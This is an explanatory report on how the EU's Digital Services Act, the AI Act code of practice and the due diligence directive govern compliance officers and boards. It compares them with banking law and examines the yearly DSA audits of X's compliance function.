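# Compliance functions and board duties for AI companies under the EU's Digital Services Act, AI Act code of practice and due diligence directive

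## What do compliance officers, risk officers and boards do, and which EU laws regulate them?

Large companies employ people to monitor the risks their business creates. A bank has a chief risk officer, and a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) has staff who test new models for dangerous abilities before release. An employee who judges a product too risky usually reports to managers who gain from releasing it, because the launch brings in revenue or keeps the company level with a competitor. The same managers often set the employee's pay and budget, and they may release the product even if the employee is right about the risk.

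The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online services to set up an independent compliance function, a unit separate from the business it monitors that checks whether the company follows the law. A code of practice under the AI Act commits developers of the most capable AI models to deciding who in the company is responsible for severe risks. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) requires very large companies to build checks for harm to human rights and the environment into their policies.

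Senior employees who monitor risk or compliance have various job titles, such as chief risk officer, head of compliance or head of safety. Here, "risk officer" refers to all of them. How much they can achieve depends largely on their relationship with the company's leaders.

### The management body

EU legislation uses the term "management body" for both the people who direct a company and those who supervise them. The term applies whether they sit on one board or two, so it fits the different company laws of the member states.

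A management body has an executive function and a supervisory function. The chief executive and other executives run the business, deciding what to build and when to release it. Non-executive directors or a separate supervisory board oversee those executives. The DSA, adopted in 2022, refers to both functions as the management body's "supervisory and managerial functions".

Many companies combine management and supervision in a single board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) includes a sample organisation chart for an AI company with this structure, in which the board of directors, including a risk committee and an audit committee, sits above the chief executive. A German stock corporation instead has a management board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which appoints, monitors and can dismiss the management board. Nobody may sit on both.

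The difference matters for anyone who has a right to report to "the management body". In the German company, an officer who reports only to the management board reports to the executives, who may be the ones pressing for a release. In a company with a single board, the non-executives also hear the report, though often with the chief executive in the room.

### The three lines model

Below the board, many companies divide risk management according to the three lines model. Its origins are unclear, but Schuett traces the first explicit mention to 2003, probably in a report by the UK's Financial Services Authority or a paper by Roman Kräussl. The model spread after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, when banking regulators began to recommend it.

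The first line consists of the business units that make and sell the product. They create the risks and are responsible for managing them. In Schuett's chart, this line includes the product and research teams, among them a team under a head of alignment (alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend). The second line, which includes risk management and compliance, helps the business units manage risk but also monitors and challenges them. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board independent assurance about how well the first two lines manage risk.

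Compliance, risk management and internal audit have different roles when a company releases a model. Compliance staff check whether the company has met its legal duties, for instance whether the model's documentation is complete. Risk managers assess how likely the model is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, and they may object to a release that is lawful. Internal auditors would check whether the risk team ran the tests it reported and whether anybody acted on the results. They would not normally redo the compliance or risk work.

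Internal audit reports to the board, but the second line is part of management, so in the basic version of the model a risk officer still ultimately answers to the chief executive. Schuett cites critics of this arrangement. Arndorfer and Minto argued in a 2015 analysis that second-line staff are often too close to the profit-seekers and come to share their appetite for risk, and that they often lack the expertise to challenge the first line. Zhivitskaya pointed out that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

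The model is nonetheless very common. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88% overall and 96% among financial institutions. But in 2023 Schuett found no public sign that big technology companies or AI research labs had adopted the model, although the big technology companies all seemed to have internal audit.

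Schuett found no high-quality study showing whether the model reduces risk. There is some evidence, but only for internal audit. In one survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of units that had not been audited. The sample was small, and the survey measured perceptions. The model seems most useful as a vocabulary for dividing up the work, since each company still decides whether the second line can stop anything.

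### The three EU instruments

The DSA is a regulation, so it binds companies directly, without national legislation. It covers online intermediaries generally, but its strictest duties, including the compliance function, apply only to very large online platforms and search engines. These are services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated. The Commission and national authorities share enforcement of the Act, and the Commission leads on the largest services. It can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to a summary by the law professor Steve Peers. On 6 November 2026 the Commission's list had 28 designated services, including ChatGPT, which was added in August. By then the Commission had fined X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million.

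The AI Act is also a binding regulation, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many kinds of task. Providers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that do not sign have the same legal duties, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may show compliance by other appropriate means. The code's safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones. Commitment 8 in that chapter covers who within the company is responsible for that risk.

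The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these providers. Their duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, while providers of older models have until August 2027. The Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require measures to reduce risk and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

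So far the Office has moved gradually. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission wrote that most of the relevant providers had signed the code, and that "technical compliance dialogues" with them were its preferred first tool. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more detail about recent safety incidents. Uuk also summarised an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers called for full enforcement. They complained, among other things, that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare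 about themselves. If they are right, it matters a good deal whether somebody inside the company can check those declarations before they go out.

The CSDDD is a directive, so it applies to companies through the national laws that member states pass to implement it. It concerns harm to human rights and the environment in a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its chain of business partners. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), usually called the Omnibus I Directive, narrowed it considerably. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million (Noerr, *CSDDD*, 2026). For non-EU companies, the main test is turnover of more than €1.5 billion within the EU, regardless of the number of employees. National supervisory authorities will enforce the rules, with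 penalties of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to pass their laws and must apply them from 26 July 2029, so as of December 2026 no company has to comply yet.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

The DSA and the AI Act both use the term "systemic risk", and they mean different things by it.

| | Digital Services Act, Article 34 | AI Act, Article 3(65) |
|---|---|---|
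| Where the risk comes from | The design, functioning or use of a very large online platform or search engine | The high-impact capabilities of a general-purpose AI model |
| Which harms count | Spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors and people's well-being | A significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, that can spread at scale |
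| When the company must assess it | At least once a year, and before deploying features likely to have a critical impact on these risks | Under the code, before the model goes on the market, and repeatedly afterwards |
| Example | A recommender system that steers teenagers towards content about self-harm | A model that can help attackers break into a power grid |

The DSA and AI Act definitions include some of the same harms, such as damage to fundamental rights and public security, but the DSA's definition concerns risks from services and the AI Act's concerns risks from models. The code of practice narrows the AI Act's definition by naming four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

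A company that runs a chatbot on its own model may face both kinds of risk and may well assign them to different people. An officer who monitors the chatbot's effects on its users under the DSA does not automatically have a say in judging whether the underlying model is too good at writing malicious code. The CSDDD uses its own term, "adverse impacts" on human rights and the environment, rather than either definition of risk.

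### Six tests of authority

A risk officer has authority if they can change, delay or stop a decision. Six tests are a better guide to this than the officer's title or place on the organisation chart. The tests depend on one another. For example, the power to stop a release is little use to an officer who never sees the safety test results, or whom the chief executive can dismiss for using it. Suppose that an AI company is about to release a new model and its risk officer believes that the safety testing is incomplete.

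1. Who appoints and removes the officer? Someone who owes the job to the chief executive takes a personal risk by opposing the chief executive's release date, and takes much less of one if only the non-executive directors can end the appointment.

2. To whom does the officer report? If the officer's doubts about the model go to the head of product, the board may hear of them only after the release, or never.

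3. What may the officer see? An officer who receives the product team's two-page summary, without the raw test results, cannot tell whether the team tested the model's hacking abilities thoroughly or tried a few prompts and stopped.

4. What staff, money and computing power does the officer have? Computing power is the unusual item here, although the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes it among the resources that signatories must provide. Without a share of their own, the officer has to ask the team that wants to release the model for the chips needed to test it.

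5. Can the officer delay or stop a decision? Under the code, signatories go ahead only if they have found the systemic risks acceptable, but a rule that binds the company need not give any particular person the power to invoke it. On the day of the release, what counts is whether the model can go out without the officer's signature.

6. What must happen when the officer is overruled? The possibilities range from nothing at all, through written reasons and a report to the non-executive directors, to notifying a regulator. A chief executive who has to explain in writing to the board why the model went out with its testing unfinished may prefer to wait for the results.

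## What does the Digital Services Act require of the compliance function and the management body?

Article 41 of the DSA sets out the rules on the compliance function. Its first four paragraphs cover the function and its head, and the last three cover the management body. The rules apply to the provider of a very large platform or search engine from four months after the Commission notifies it of the designation. The Commission designated ChatGPT in August 2026, so its provider should come under the rules in December.

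### The compliance function and its tasks

The Digital Services Act requires the provider to set up a compliance function independent of its operational functions, which presumably means the teams that build, run and sell the service. The function needs only "one or more compliance officers", including its head. It must have "sufficient authority, stature and resources", as well as access to the management body, to monitor whether the company complies with the Act. The Act doesn't define these terms or set a minimum budget.

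The head of the compliance function must be an independent senior manager with "distinct responsibility" for it. A head of public affairs who ran compliance as a second job would probably not qualify. The head of compliance reports directly to the management body and may warn it about breaches of the Act and about the systemic risks listed in Article 34, such as harm to minors or elections. The head can therefore raise a risk before anyone has established that the company broke a rule.

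The company may not remove the head of the compliance function without the management body's prior approval. It must also give the head's name and contact details to the Commission and to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority for the DSA in the country where the company is established.

Compliance officers have six tasks:

- cooperating with the Commission and the national coordinator;
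- ensuring that the company identifies and properly reports all the Article 34 risks, and that it takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them;
- organising and supervising the company's side of the yearly independent audit;
- informing and advising managers and employees about their duties under the Act;
- monitoring the company's compliance with the Act;
- monitoring its compliance with any commitments it has made under the DSA's codes of conduct and crisis protocols.

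Most of the compliance officers' tasks under Article 41 are ordinary compliance work, but ensuring that the company identifies and mitigates risks is closer to what a bank would call risk management. Officers must judge, for example, whether a recommender system harms teenagers and whether the proposed remedy works, as well as whether the paperwork is in order. The yearly audit also covers Article 41, so the officers help to organise an audit of their own function.

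### The management body's own duties

The management body must define, oversee and be accountable for the arrangements that keep the compliance function independent. These arrangements include dividing responsibilities within the company, preventing conflicts of interest and managing systemic risks soundly.

At least once a year, the management body must approve and review the company's policies for "taking up, managing, monitoring and mitigating" those risks. "Taking up" implies that the directors must approve how much risk the company will accept from, for example, a feature that introduces teenagers to strangers. The phrase fits a bank better than a social network, because a bank deliberately takes risks whenever it lends.

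The management body must also devote enough time to risk management, take an active part in decisions about it and ensure that it has adequate resources. Directors who approved a slide deck once a year without discussing it would meet the deadline but would hardly be actively involved. The Act does not require them to approve individual products. It refers only to "decisions related to risk management", so it is unclear whether launching a single feature counts.

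### How the text changed after 2020

The European Commission's draft of December 2020 was much weaker. Its Article 32 required platforms to appoint compliance officers, who could be outside contractors. They had four tasks, none of which concerned identifying or reducing systemic risks, and they reported to the "highest management level". The platform had to give them resources and let them work independently. But the draft did not provide for a head of compliance, protect anyone from removal or give the management body any compliance duties. It resembled the EU's rules on data protection officers, who can also be contractors and report to the highest level of management.

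The stronger design emerged during the negotiations. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) records that a working party of member states discussed the draft at 41 meetings. The version that ministers adopted in November 2021 contained "more detailed provisions" on what was now a compliance function, according to SCL's *Council of the European Union agrees proposals for digital markets and services legislation*. Council minutes show that ministers adopted their position on the Digital Markets Act (DMA) at the same meeting.

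The DMA is a competition law for "gatekeepers", the large platforms on which other businesses depend to reach customers. Its Article 28, which Prighter's *Compliance function* reproduces, is almost the same as Article 41 of the DSA, including the rule on removal. The main difference is that Article 28 concerns compliance with the DMA. A gatekeeper's head of compliance may warn about risks of non-compliance, and the management body approves compliance policies, but the compliance officers are not responsible for ensuring that the company reduces harm to society.

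### The banking model

Much of the wording that the DSA and DMA share is so close to Article 76 of the Capital Requirements Directive, the EU's main law on the governance of banks, that it almost certainly comes from there. Article 76 has required banks to have an independent risk management function since 2013. Under the 2013 text, reproduced in *Prudential Supervision*, the function must have "sufficient authority, stature, resources and access to the management body". Its head must be an independent senior manager with distinct responsibility, who can raise concerns and warn the management body.

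Article 41 of the DSA omits two qualifications that applied to a bank's risk function. The risk function could report to the management body "in its supervisory function, independent from senior management", and only the management body in its supervisory function could approve the removal of the risk function's head.

In 2024 the European Parliament and Council revised Article 76 and extended these protections to the heads of compliance and internal audit. *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024) gave member states until 10 January 2026 to change their laws. *CRD VI explained* (2026), a guide by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes the greater emphasis on "genuine independence" for control functions, which are risk management, compliance and internal audit.

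| | DSA, Article 41 | DMA, Article 28 | Banks, Article 76 as revised in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of | Operational functions | Operational functions | Operational functions, executives on the management body and other senior managers |
| Reports directly to | Management body | Management body | Management body in its supervisory function |
| May warn about | Systemic risks and breaches of the Act | Risks of non-compliance | Developments in risk that may affect the bank |
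| Part in risk decisions | No binding rule for the compliance function | No binding rule for the compliance function | Risk function takes an active part in all material decisions |
| Who must approve removal of the head | Management body | Management body | Management body in its supervisory function |
| Review of policies by the management body | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least every two years |

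The DSA is stricter than banking law on the yearly review, but a bank's officers have the stronger position on the other points. Large banks must have a risk committee of non-executives only. That committee and the supervisory side of the management body decide what risk information they receive and how often. The DSA requires no such committee, so a platform's executives can largely decide what risk information the directors receive.

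Banking law also makes individuals more accountable than Article 41 does. According to Clifford Chance's *CRD6* (2024), banks must now keep statements of what each senior person is responsible for, and penalties can apply to "key function holders". The definition reproduced by Lawplayer includes the heads of control functions in that group. Article 41 lets the company decide how to divide responsibilities and sets no personal penalties. Personal liability gives an officer a reason to object in writing, although it may also deter good candidates.

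Investment firms, such as brokers, need a risk committee of non-executives if their assets averaged more than €100 million over the previous four years, according to the version of the rules that Better Regulation reproduces. Under separate EU rules, in Delegated Regulation 2017/565, the management body appoints and replaces the compliance officer. Like the DSA, these rules do not reserve that decision to the supervisory function, but they cover appointment as well as removal, and they give the compliance function access to all relevant information.

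### When the chief executive wants the officer gone

Article 41 does not specify who appoints the head of compliance. The chief executive can choose the candidate, but the management body must make sure that the person is senior, qualified and independent.

The missing reference to the supervisory function could decide whether a head of compliance is removed. Suppose a video platform is about to launch a new recommender system. The head of compliance has warned that it will show teenagers more content about self-harm, and the chief executive would like to replace the head with someone more cooperative.

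The DSA does not define "management body", so if the platform is a German stock corporation, whose approval the chief executive needs depends on which of its two boards counts. If it is the management board, the chief executive only has to persuade fellow executives, who may want the launch just as much. In a German bank, by contrast, the chief executive would need the approval of the supervisory board, on which no executive may sit.

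In a company with a single board, the whole board would decide under the DSA whether to dismiss the head of compliance. The chief executive would presumably vote and perhaps chair the board. The rule still helps the head of compliance, since the other directors would hear of any proposed dismissal and may ask why. Banking law reduces the chief executive's influence further, because supervisors can no longer allow one person to be both chair and chief executive, as Clifford Chance notes.

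The banking rule has its own weaknesses. It defines the supervisory function by its role, so where a bank has a single board, the rule does not expressly bar a chief executive who sits on that board from the vote. A respondent in the European Banking Authority's *Response to consultation on revised Guidelines on internal governance under CRD* also read the draft guidelines as allowing an executive member of the management body to head a control function. The UK's version of the rule, in the PRA Rulebook's *Risk Committee*, requires only the approval of "the management body", as the DSA does.

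A dismissed head of compliance could still argue that the DSA requires the non-executives to decide, because the management body must prevent conflicts of interest and executives have an obvious one when they vote to remove somebody who has just warned against their own project. That conflict is a good reason for a company to send the decision to its non-executives, but it probably isn't enough to show that the law requires it. The legislators could have used the narrower phrase from banking law, but left it out of both the DSA and the DMA. Article 41 also mentions both functions of the management body together, which suggests that the term covers both.

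The protection against removal is narrow, whichever directors decide. It covers only the head of compliance. The company does not need particular grounds for a removal or have to explain it to the regulator, although the Commission would notice when it received the new head's name. The rule also does not prevent a pay cut or a reorganisation that leaves the head with the title but little work. Against either, the head would have to rely on the vaguer requirements of independence and sufficient resources.

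### Reporting, information and resources

The head of compliance's clearest right is to report directly to the management body. The head of product cannot lawfully insist on receiving a warning about the recommender system first and deciding whether to pass it on.

The Act is less clear about who must receive the compliance head's reports. *DSA Recital 99*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes the head as reporting to "the management", which sounds more like the executives than the board. *Risk-Based Digital Compliance and Organisational Roles in EU Regulation* (2025) reads the Act as requiring a direct line to the board. Under Article 41 itself, a company with two boards could probably send the reports to its executives alone. Many providers also operate in the EU through a subsidiary, and it is unclear whether the subsidiary's board or the parent's counts as the management body.

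Article 41 is weakest on compliance officers' access to information. It gives them a right of access to the management body, but no express right to see data, internal research or test results. Article 37 requires the company to give its outside auditors access to all relevant data and premises, to answer their questions, and not to hamper or unduly influence their work. The annual auditors therefore have a firmer legal claim to the recommender system's test results than the company's own compliance officers.

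The officer can argue that the right follows from the tasks, since nobody can monitor a system without seeing how it performs. The recital supports this argument by stating that companies should involve the compliance function "properly and in a timely manner" in all issues under the Act, including risk assessments and specific measures against risk. But a recital helps interpret a law and does not create a duty by itself. In banking, the equivalent rule is in the binding text, which requires the risk function to take an active part in all material risk decisions.

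The Digital Services Act requires the compliance function to have sufficient resources and the management body to ensure adequate resources for managing systemic risks. Neither provision gives the function a budget that it controls. If the head of compliance wants engineers to test a new recommender system using accounts set up as 14-year-olds, the engineers will probably come from the team that built the system.

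### A duty to "ensure" without a power to stop

Article 41 requires compliance officers to "ensure" that the company identifies its systemic risks and takes effective measures against them, but it gives them no power to stop a launch. The word "ensure" seems to come from banking rules, whose 2013 wording requires the risk function to ensure that the bank identifies, measures and properly reports all material risks. A risk function with good information can do most of that itself. The DSA also requires mitigation, which usually means changing a product that another team controls.

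The word "ensure" could be read strongly, so that "sufficient authority" would have to include some power over engineers, because an officer without it cannot ensure that they change a recommender system. A company whose product team was free to ignore the compliance function would then be in breach of Article 41 even before any harm occurred.

The rest of the article fits a weaker reading better. It gives the function authority to monitor compliance, and the head's right to warn the management body does not reduce that body's own responsibilities. Articles 34 and 35 also place the duties to assess and reduce risk on the company. On this reading, the officers must make sure the company has a process for finding and reducing risks, and must alert the management body when that process fails. Their position is uncomfortable because, if the measures do not work, executives who rejected their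 advice can still point out that ensuring effective measures was the officers' job.

Compliance officers have some leverage before a launch because Article 34 requires a risk assessment before critical features go live. If the product team has skipped the assessment for a new recommender system, the head of compliance can tell the directors that launching it would be unlawful. Directors will find that harder to dismiss than a disagreement about how many teenagers might come to harm. Once an assessment exists, however thin, the head of compliance has to argue that it is inadequate, and the directors can side with the product team on that judgement.

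### Should the board keep the last word?

There is a reasonable case for the DSA's choice. The directors answer for the company as a whole, and under the 2013 banking text the management body keeps "overall responsibility for risks". If a compliance officer could veto a launch, directors and product teams might rely on the officer's consent and stop examining the risk themselves.

Many decisions under the DSA also involve difficult trade-offs. Measures against systemic risk must be proportionate, and companies must consider how those measures affect fundamental rights. Removing more posts about self-harm may protect some teenagers but silence others who are looking for help. An officer whose career suffers only when something goes wrong has a reason to block too much. An officer who formally approves each launch also becomes part of the operations that the compliance function is supposed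 to be independent of, and would later have to monitor the results of their own decisions.

The argument against this arrangement is that a board may meet only a few times a year, while a platform changes its product continually. The DSA does not require the management body to approve each launch, so a product with an unresolved objection still goes out unless somebody senior intervenes. Directors also depend on executives for much of what they know, and some directors may be executives themselves. The chief executive can therefore easily end up making the decision, with the board finding out later.

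Most of the arguments for the board support giving it the final say, but they do not justify going ahead with a launch before it has decided. A company could let the head of compliance briefly suspend a high-risk launch until the non-executives have heard both sides and voted. The directors would remain responsible, and the head of compliance could delay a product but not cancel it. Article 41 allows such a rule but does not require it. Article 76 does not give bank risk officers a veto, and whether their stronger position makes banks safer is an empirical question.

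### What happens after a warning

Under Article 41, the head of compliance may warn the management body, but the directors do not have to reply, give reasons or record the warning in their minutes. Ignoring a warning is risky because directors have a general duty to take an active part in risk decisions, but they could probably meet that duty by discussing the warning briefly and then going ahead with a launch.

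The DSA treats the outside auditors' advice differently from the head of compliance's warnings. If the auditors' opinion is not fully positive, the company has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry out their recommendations. It must justify rejecting any recommendation and describe what it has done instead. It must send this report to the regulators and publish it, with the audit, within three months of receiving the audit. The legislators could have applied the same procedure to the head of compliance's warnings, perhaps without the publication. The DSA does not require the company to publish these warnings.

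A warning may still reach the Commission through the risk assessment file, because companies must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and hand them over on request. A head of compliance who objects to the recommender system would therefore be wise to put a written objection in that file. Compliance officers' tasks also include cooperating with the Commission, which might offer a more direct route. But the Act leaves open whether the head may approach the Commission unprompted or should only answer its questions, and it contains no specific protection for a head who approaches it.

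The Act lets regulators put pressure on the management body, but only late in the process. The 2020 draft let national authorities require the management body to draw up an action plan for ending an infringement once they had exhausted their other powers. The European Parliament (2022) wanted to set a maximum of three months for drawing up the plan, but the final Act does not include this limit.

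*Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that after the Commission formally finds a breach by one of the largest services, it must place the company under enhanced supervision and monitor its progress on an action plan. If that fails, the Commission can ask the national coordinator to seek a temporary restriction of access to the service. By then, the recommender system that the head of compliance warned about could have been running for years.

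## Have compliance functions under the Digital Services Act had real authority?

Nearly all of the largest online services now have the compliance function that Article 41 of the DSA requires, and auditors have approved almost all of them. It is much less clear whether compliance officers can change a decision. Most of the public evidence comes from yearly audits, in which auditors look closely at charters, reporting lines and minutes, but rarely at what happens when a compliance officer and a product team disagree.

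### How the yearly audit works

Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. To limit the resulting conflict of interest, the DSA bars auditors from accepting a fee that depends on the result, from auditing the same company for more than ten years in a row, and from selling it related services in the year before or after the audit.

The auditor gives a separate conclusion on each obligation: "positive" if the company complied, "positive with comments" if it broadly complied but could improve, and "negative" if it did not comply. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence may decline to give a conclusion, but must explain why.

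One negative conclusion is enough to make an audit's overall opinion negative, so that opinion reveals little about the compliance function. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion in the second round of audits, even though 79% of the individual conclusions were positive.

Article 41 has seven paragraphs, and auditors usually assess each one. Their main difficulty is that the phrase "sufficient authority" is undefined, which gives the company some say in the standard. In *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, a 2025 audit by the accounting firm BDO, X's managers take responsibility for "making interpretations and developing benchmarks, as needed". Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* notes that some benchmarks varied significantly in the first round of audits because platforms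 interpreted terms differently. Two services that received the same conclusion may therefore not have met the same standard.

### FTI's 2024 audit of X

X's *Independent Audit*, which FTI Consulting completed in August 2024, covers the first year that the DSA applied to X. X assigned DSA duties to a compliance function in 2023, but FTI could see little of how the function had worked in its early months. The compliance officer at the time of the audit had started in March 2024, the same month FTI began its work.

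FTI wrote in its summary that X's compliance function had "experienced challenges in asserting its authority within the organization". FTI thought X was making progress but needed to strengthen the function's ability to influence decisions.

FTI nonetheless gave X a positive conclusion on paragraph 1, which requires sufficient authority, and made no recommendation. In its explanation, FTI wrote that it "has not been clear" whether the function had enough authority and stature, because the business had caused numerous delays after requests from compliance. FTI considered it plausible that X was still adapting to new rules. It did not specify what compliance had asked for, and some of the requests may have been for evidence for the audit itself.

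FTI took reassurance from policy documents describing the function's role and from the compliance staff's openness towards the auditors. The delays are better evidence of how the rest of X treated the compliance function, since the staff's openness only shows how they dealt with FTI.

FTI's conclusion on paragraph 2, which concerns the head of compliance, was positive with comments about its limited view of the early months. The officer had relevant experience, and a charter provided for oversight of any decision to dismiss them. However, the officer reported to the chief executive, while the DSA requires a direct line to the management body, of which a chief executive is at most one member. FTI did not discuss this difference, although the reporting line could determine whether the other directors ever hear a warning.

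Paragraph 3 lists the officers' tasks, and FTI concluded that X had assigned all of them. One task is to ensure that the company takes effective measures against systemic risks. In the same audit, FTI found X's measures ineffective and gave a negative conclusion on the duty to reduce those risks. FTI thus treated paragraph 3 as satisfied even though the measures had failed. This fits the weaker reading of "ensure", which makes the officers responsible only for the process. So a positive conclusion on paragraph 3 does not show that anybody followed the officers' advice.

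FTI quickly approved X's compliance with paragraph 4, since X had given the regulators contact details for its head of compliance. On paragraph 5, which covers the management body's arrangements for keeping the function independent, FTI reported a "high level of assurance" that the function was "suitably empowered". This is hard to reconcile with its doubts under paragraph 1, but FTI was probably checking for something different. For paragraph 5 it looked for defined roles and formal records, which X had.

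For paragraph 6, which requires yearly approval of risk policies, FTI based its positive conclusion on evidence that X had sent the required documents to the Commission, though late. This is weak evidence of board approval, because a company can send documents to a regulator without its directors having read them. FTI's summary also mentions established processes for approving the policies, but the detailed finding does not describe the directors approving anything.

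FTI was more demanding on paragraph 7, which covers the directors' part in risk decisions and the resources for managing risk. It accepted that the directors received updates on risk management. But X had redacted the records of how it reviewed and approved its risk assessment, so FTI could not tell what part the directors had played. X also provided no evidence about resources.

FTI wrote that it could not reach reasonable assurance on the board's involvement under paragraph 7. It still gave X a "positive with comments" conclusion, on the grounds that it had seen no evidence of non-compliance. X received that conclusion partly because it had withheld the evidence. FTI could have declined to conclude, as it did on X's duty to keep the documents behind its risk assessments.

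Under Article 41, FTI recommended only that X keep full minutes of meetings that review risk assessments. X agreed in its *Audit Implementation Report* to record these discussions in its board minutes from the next relevant meeting. X did not have to respond to FTI's doubts about the compliance function's authority, because FTI had made no recommendation about them.

### BDO's 2025 audit of X

X replaced FTI with BDO for the second audit, which covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. BDO gave positive conclusions on all seven paragraphs of Article 41 and made no recommendations on them. It questioned people at X and inspected documents. The published report redacts most of the names and document titles, but the descriptions give a fair idea of what BDO looked at.

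| Paragraph of Article 41 | FTI's conclusion, 2024 | Documents behind BDO's positive conclusion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Independence, authority and resources | Positive | Documents on the function's duties and reporting line; a structure approved by the board |
| 2. Head of compliance | Positive with comments | An assessment of the head's suitability; documents on independence and reporting |
| 3. Officers' tasks | Positive | A document giving the compliance team the tasks |
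| 4. Contact details | Positive | Evidence that X had sent them to the regulators |
| 5. Governance arrangements | Positive | A document setting out the board's responsibility for them |
| 6. Yearly approval of risk policies | Positive | A record of the board's review and approval |
| 7. Board involvement and resources | Positive with comments | A record of the board's involvement; apparently a list of staff and their titles |

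Some of BDO's evidence was better than FTI's. BDO saw a record of the board approving the risk policies, and described a head of compliance who reported directly to the board. X may have strengthened the role after the first audit.

But BDO did not mention the delays that had troubled FTI. A list of staff and their titles shows that X employed people to manage risk, but not whether there were enough of them. The auditor, the evidence and the reporting line all changed between the two audits, so it is impossible to tell how much the function's actual authority changed.

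BDO addressed its report to the directors of X's Irish subsidiary and tested that company's board. But the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which fined X, treated the "provider of X" as a group that also included two parent companies and Elon Musk. The decision was not about Article 41, so it does not settle whose board counts as the management body. If people above the Irish company make the important product decisions, a head of compliance could have excellent access to the Irish board but little access to those people.

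### Results across the largest services

X's good results in 2025 were typical. In KPMG's analysis of the second round, between 88% and 96% of services received a positive conclusion on each paragraph of Article 41. The lowest figure was for paragraph 7, on the board's involvement, where about 20 of the 23 services in the sample passed without comments.

A single platform, which KPMG did not name, received all the negative conclusions on Article 41. At most one service owned by Google, Meta or TikTok therefore received any. The adult webcam site Stripchat received a positive conclusion on every obligation its auditor assessed, and Snapchat received no negative conclusions.

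Results in the first round had been slightly worse. Auditors had the most remarks on paragraph 2, on the head of compliance, where 5% of conclusions were negative (about one of 19 services) and 16% were positive with comments (about three, including X). The criticisms KPMG lists include the lack of a formally established management body and of formal risk management procedures. KPMG found that by the second round compliance officers were carrying out their core tasks, and that most of the remaining problems were gaps in documents and governance. Some services had too little evidence of the compliance function's role, authority and reporting lines.

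Deloitte found that the obligations with the most positive outcomes in the first round of audits were paragraph 6 of Article 41, which covers approval of a company's risk policies, and the duty to give authorities a point of contact. The result for paragraph 6 is surprising because approving a policy on risks to children, for example, should involve some argument, while checking for a contact address is simple. The high pass rate would make more sense if auditors mostly checked that an approval had taken place.

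Both firms have an interest in this market. Deloitte, KPMG and EY carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, an analysis for the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory. The two firms' sector-wide figures therefore partly summarise their own work. The figures are useful for comparing obligations but are not independent evidence that the audits were demanding enough.

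### Do auditors check documents or influence?

John Albert read all 19 first-round audit reports, and his main criticism is that auditors mostly confined themselves to procedure. They checked whether a company had a documented process for assessing risks, whether it had linked each risk to a measure, and whether its paperwork broadly matched the Act. They seldom judged whether the measures were good enough. His criticism concerns Articles 34 and 35, on assessing and reducing systemic risks, but the two audits of X suggest that it also applies to Article 41.

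In one of Albert's examples, auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment before launch, but did not identify a particular feature that should have had one. Naming a feature would have been more useful for judging the compliance function's authority, because an auditor could then have asked whether compliance had requested an assessment and who had refused. The "TikTok Lite Rewards" programme, which Albert says TikTok withdrew from the EU as a result of overlooking a pre-launch assessment, would have been a good case to trace.

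The Commission's decision against X provides a rough check on how far to trust an auditor's positive conclusion. The Commission found that X had breached three obligations: the ban on deceptive design, the duty to keep a usable advertising repository, and the duty to give researchers access to public data. FTI's independent audit had reached a negative conclusion on deceptive design, a positive conclusion with comments on the main duty to provide the repository, and a positive conclusion on researchers' access. FTI finished the audit in August 2024, after the Commission had reached its preliminary findings in July. X cited the audit's conclusions in defending its repository.

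FTI was a relatively strict auditor, yet it and the Commission disagreed about a search tool, which anyone can try out. An auditor's positive conclusion on something as vague as "sufficient authority" therefore deserves even less confidence.

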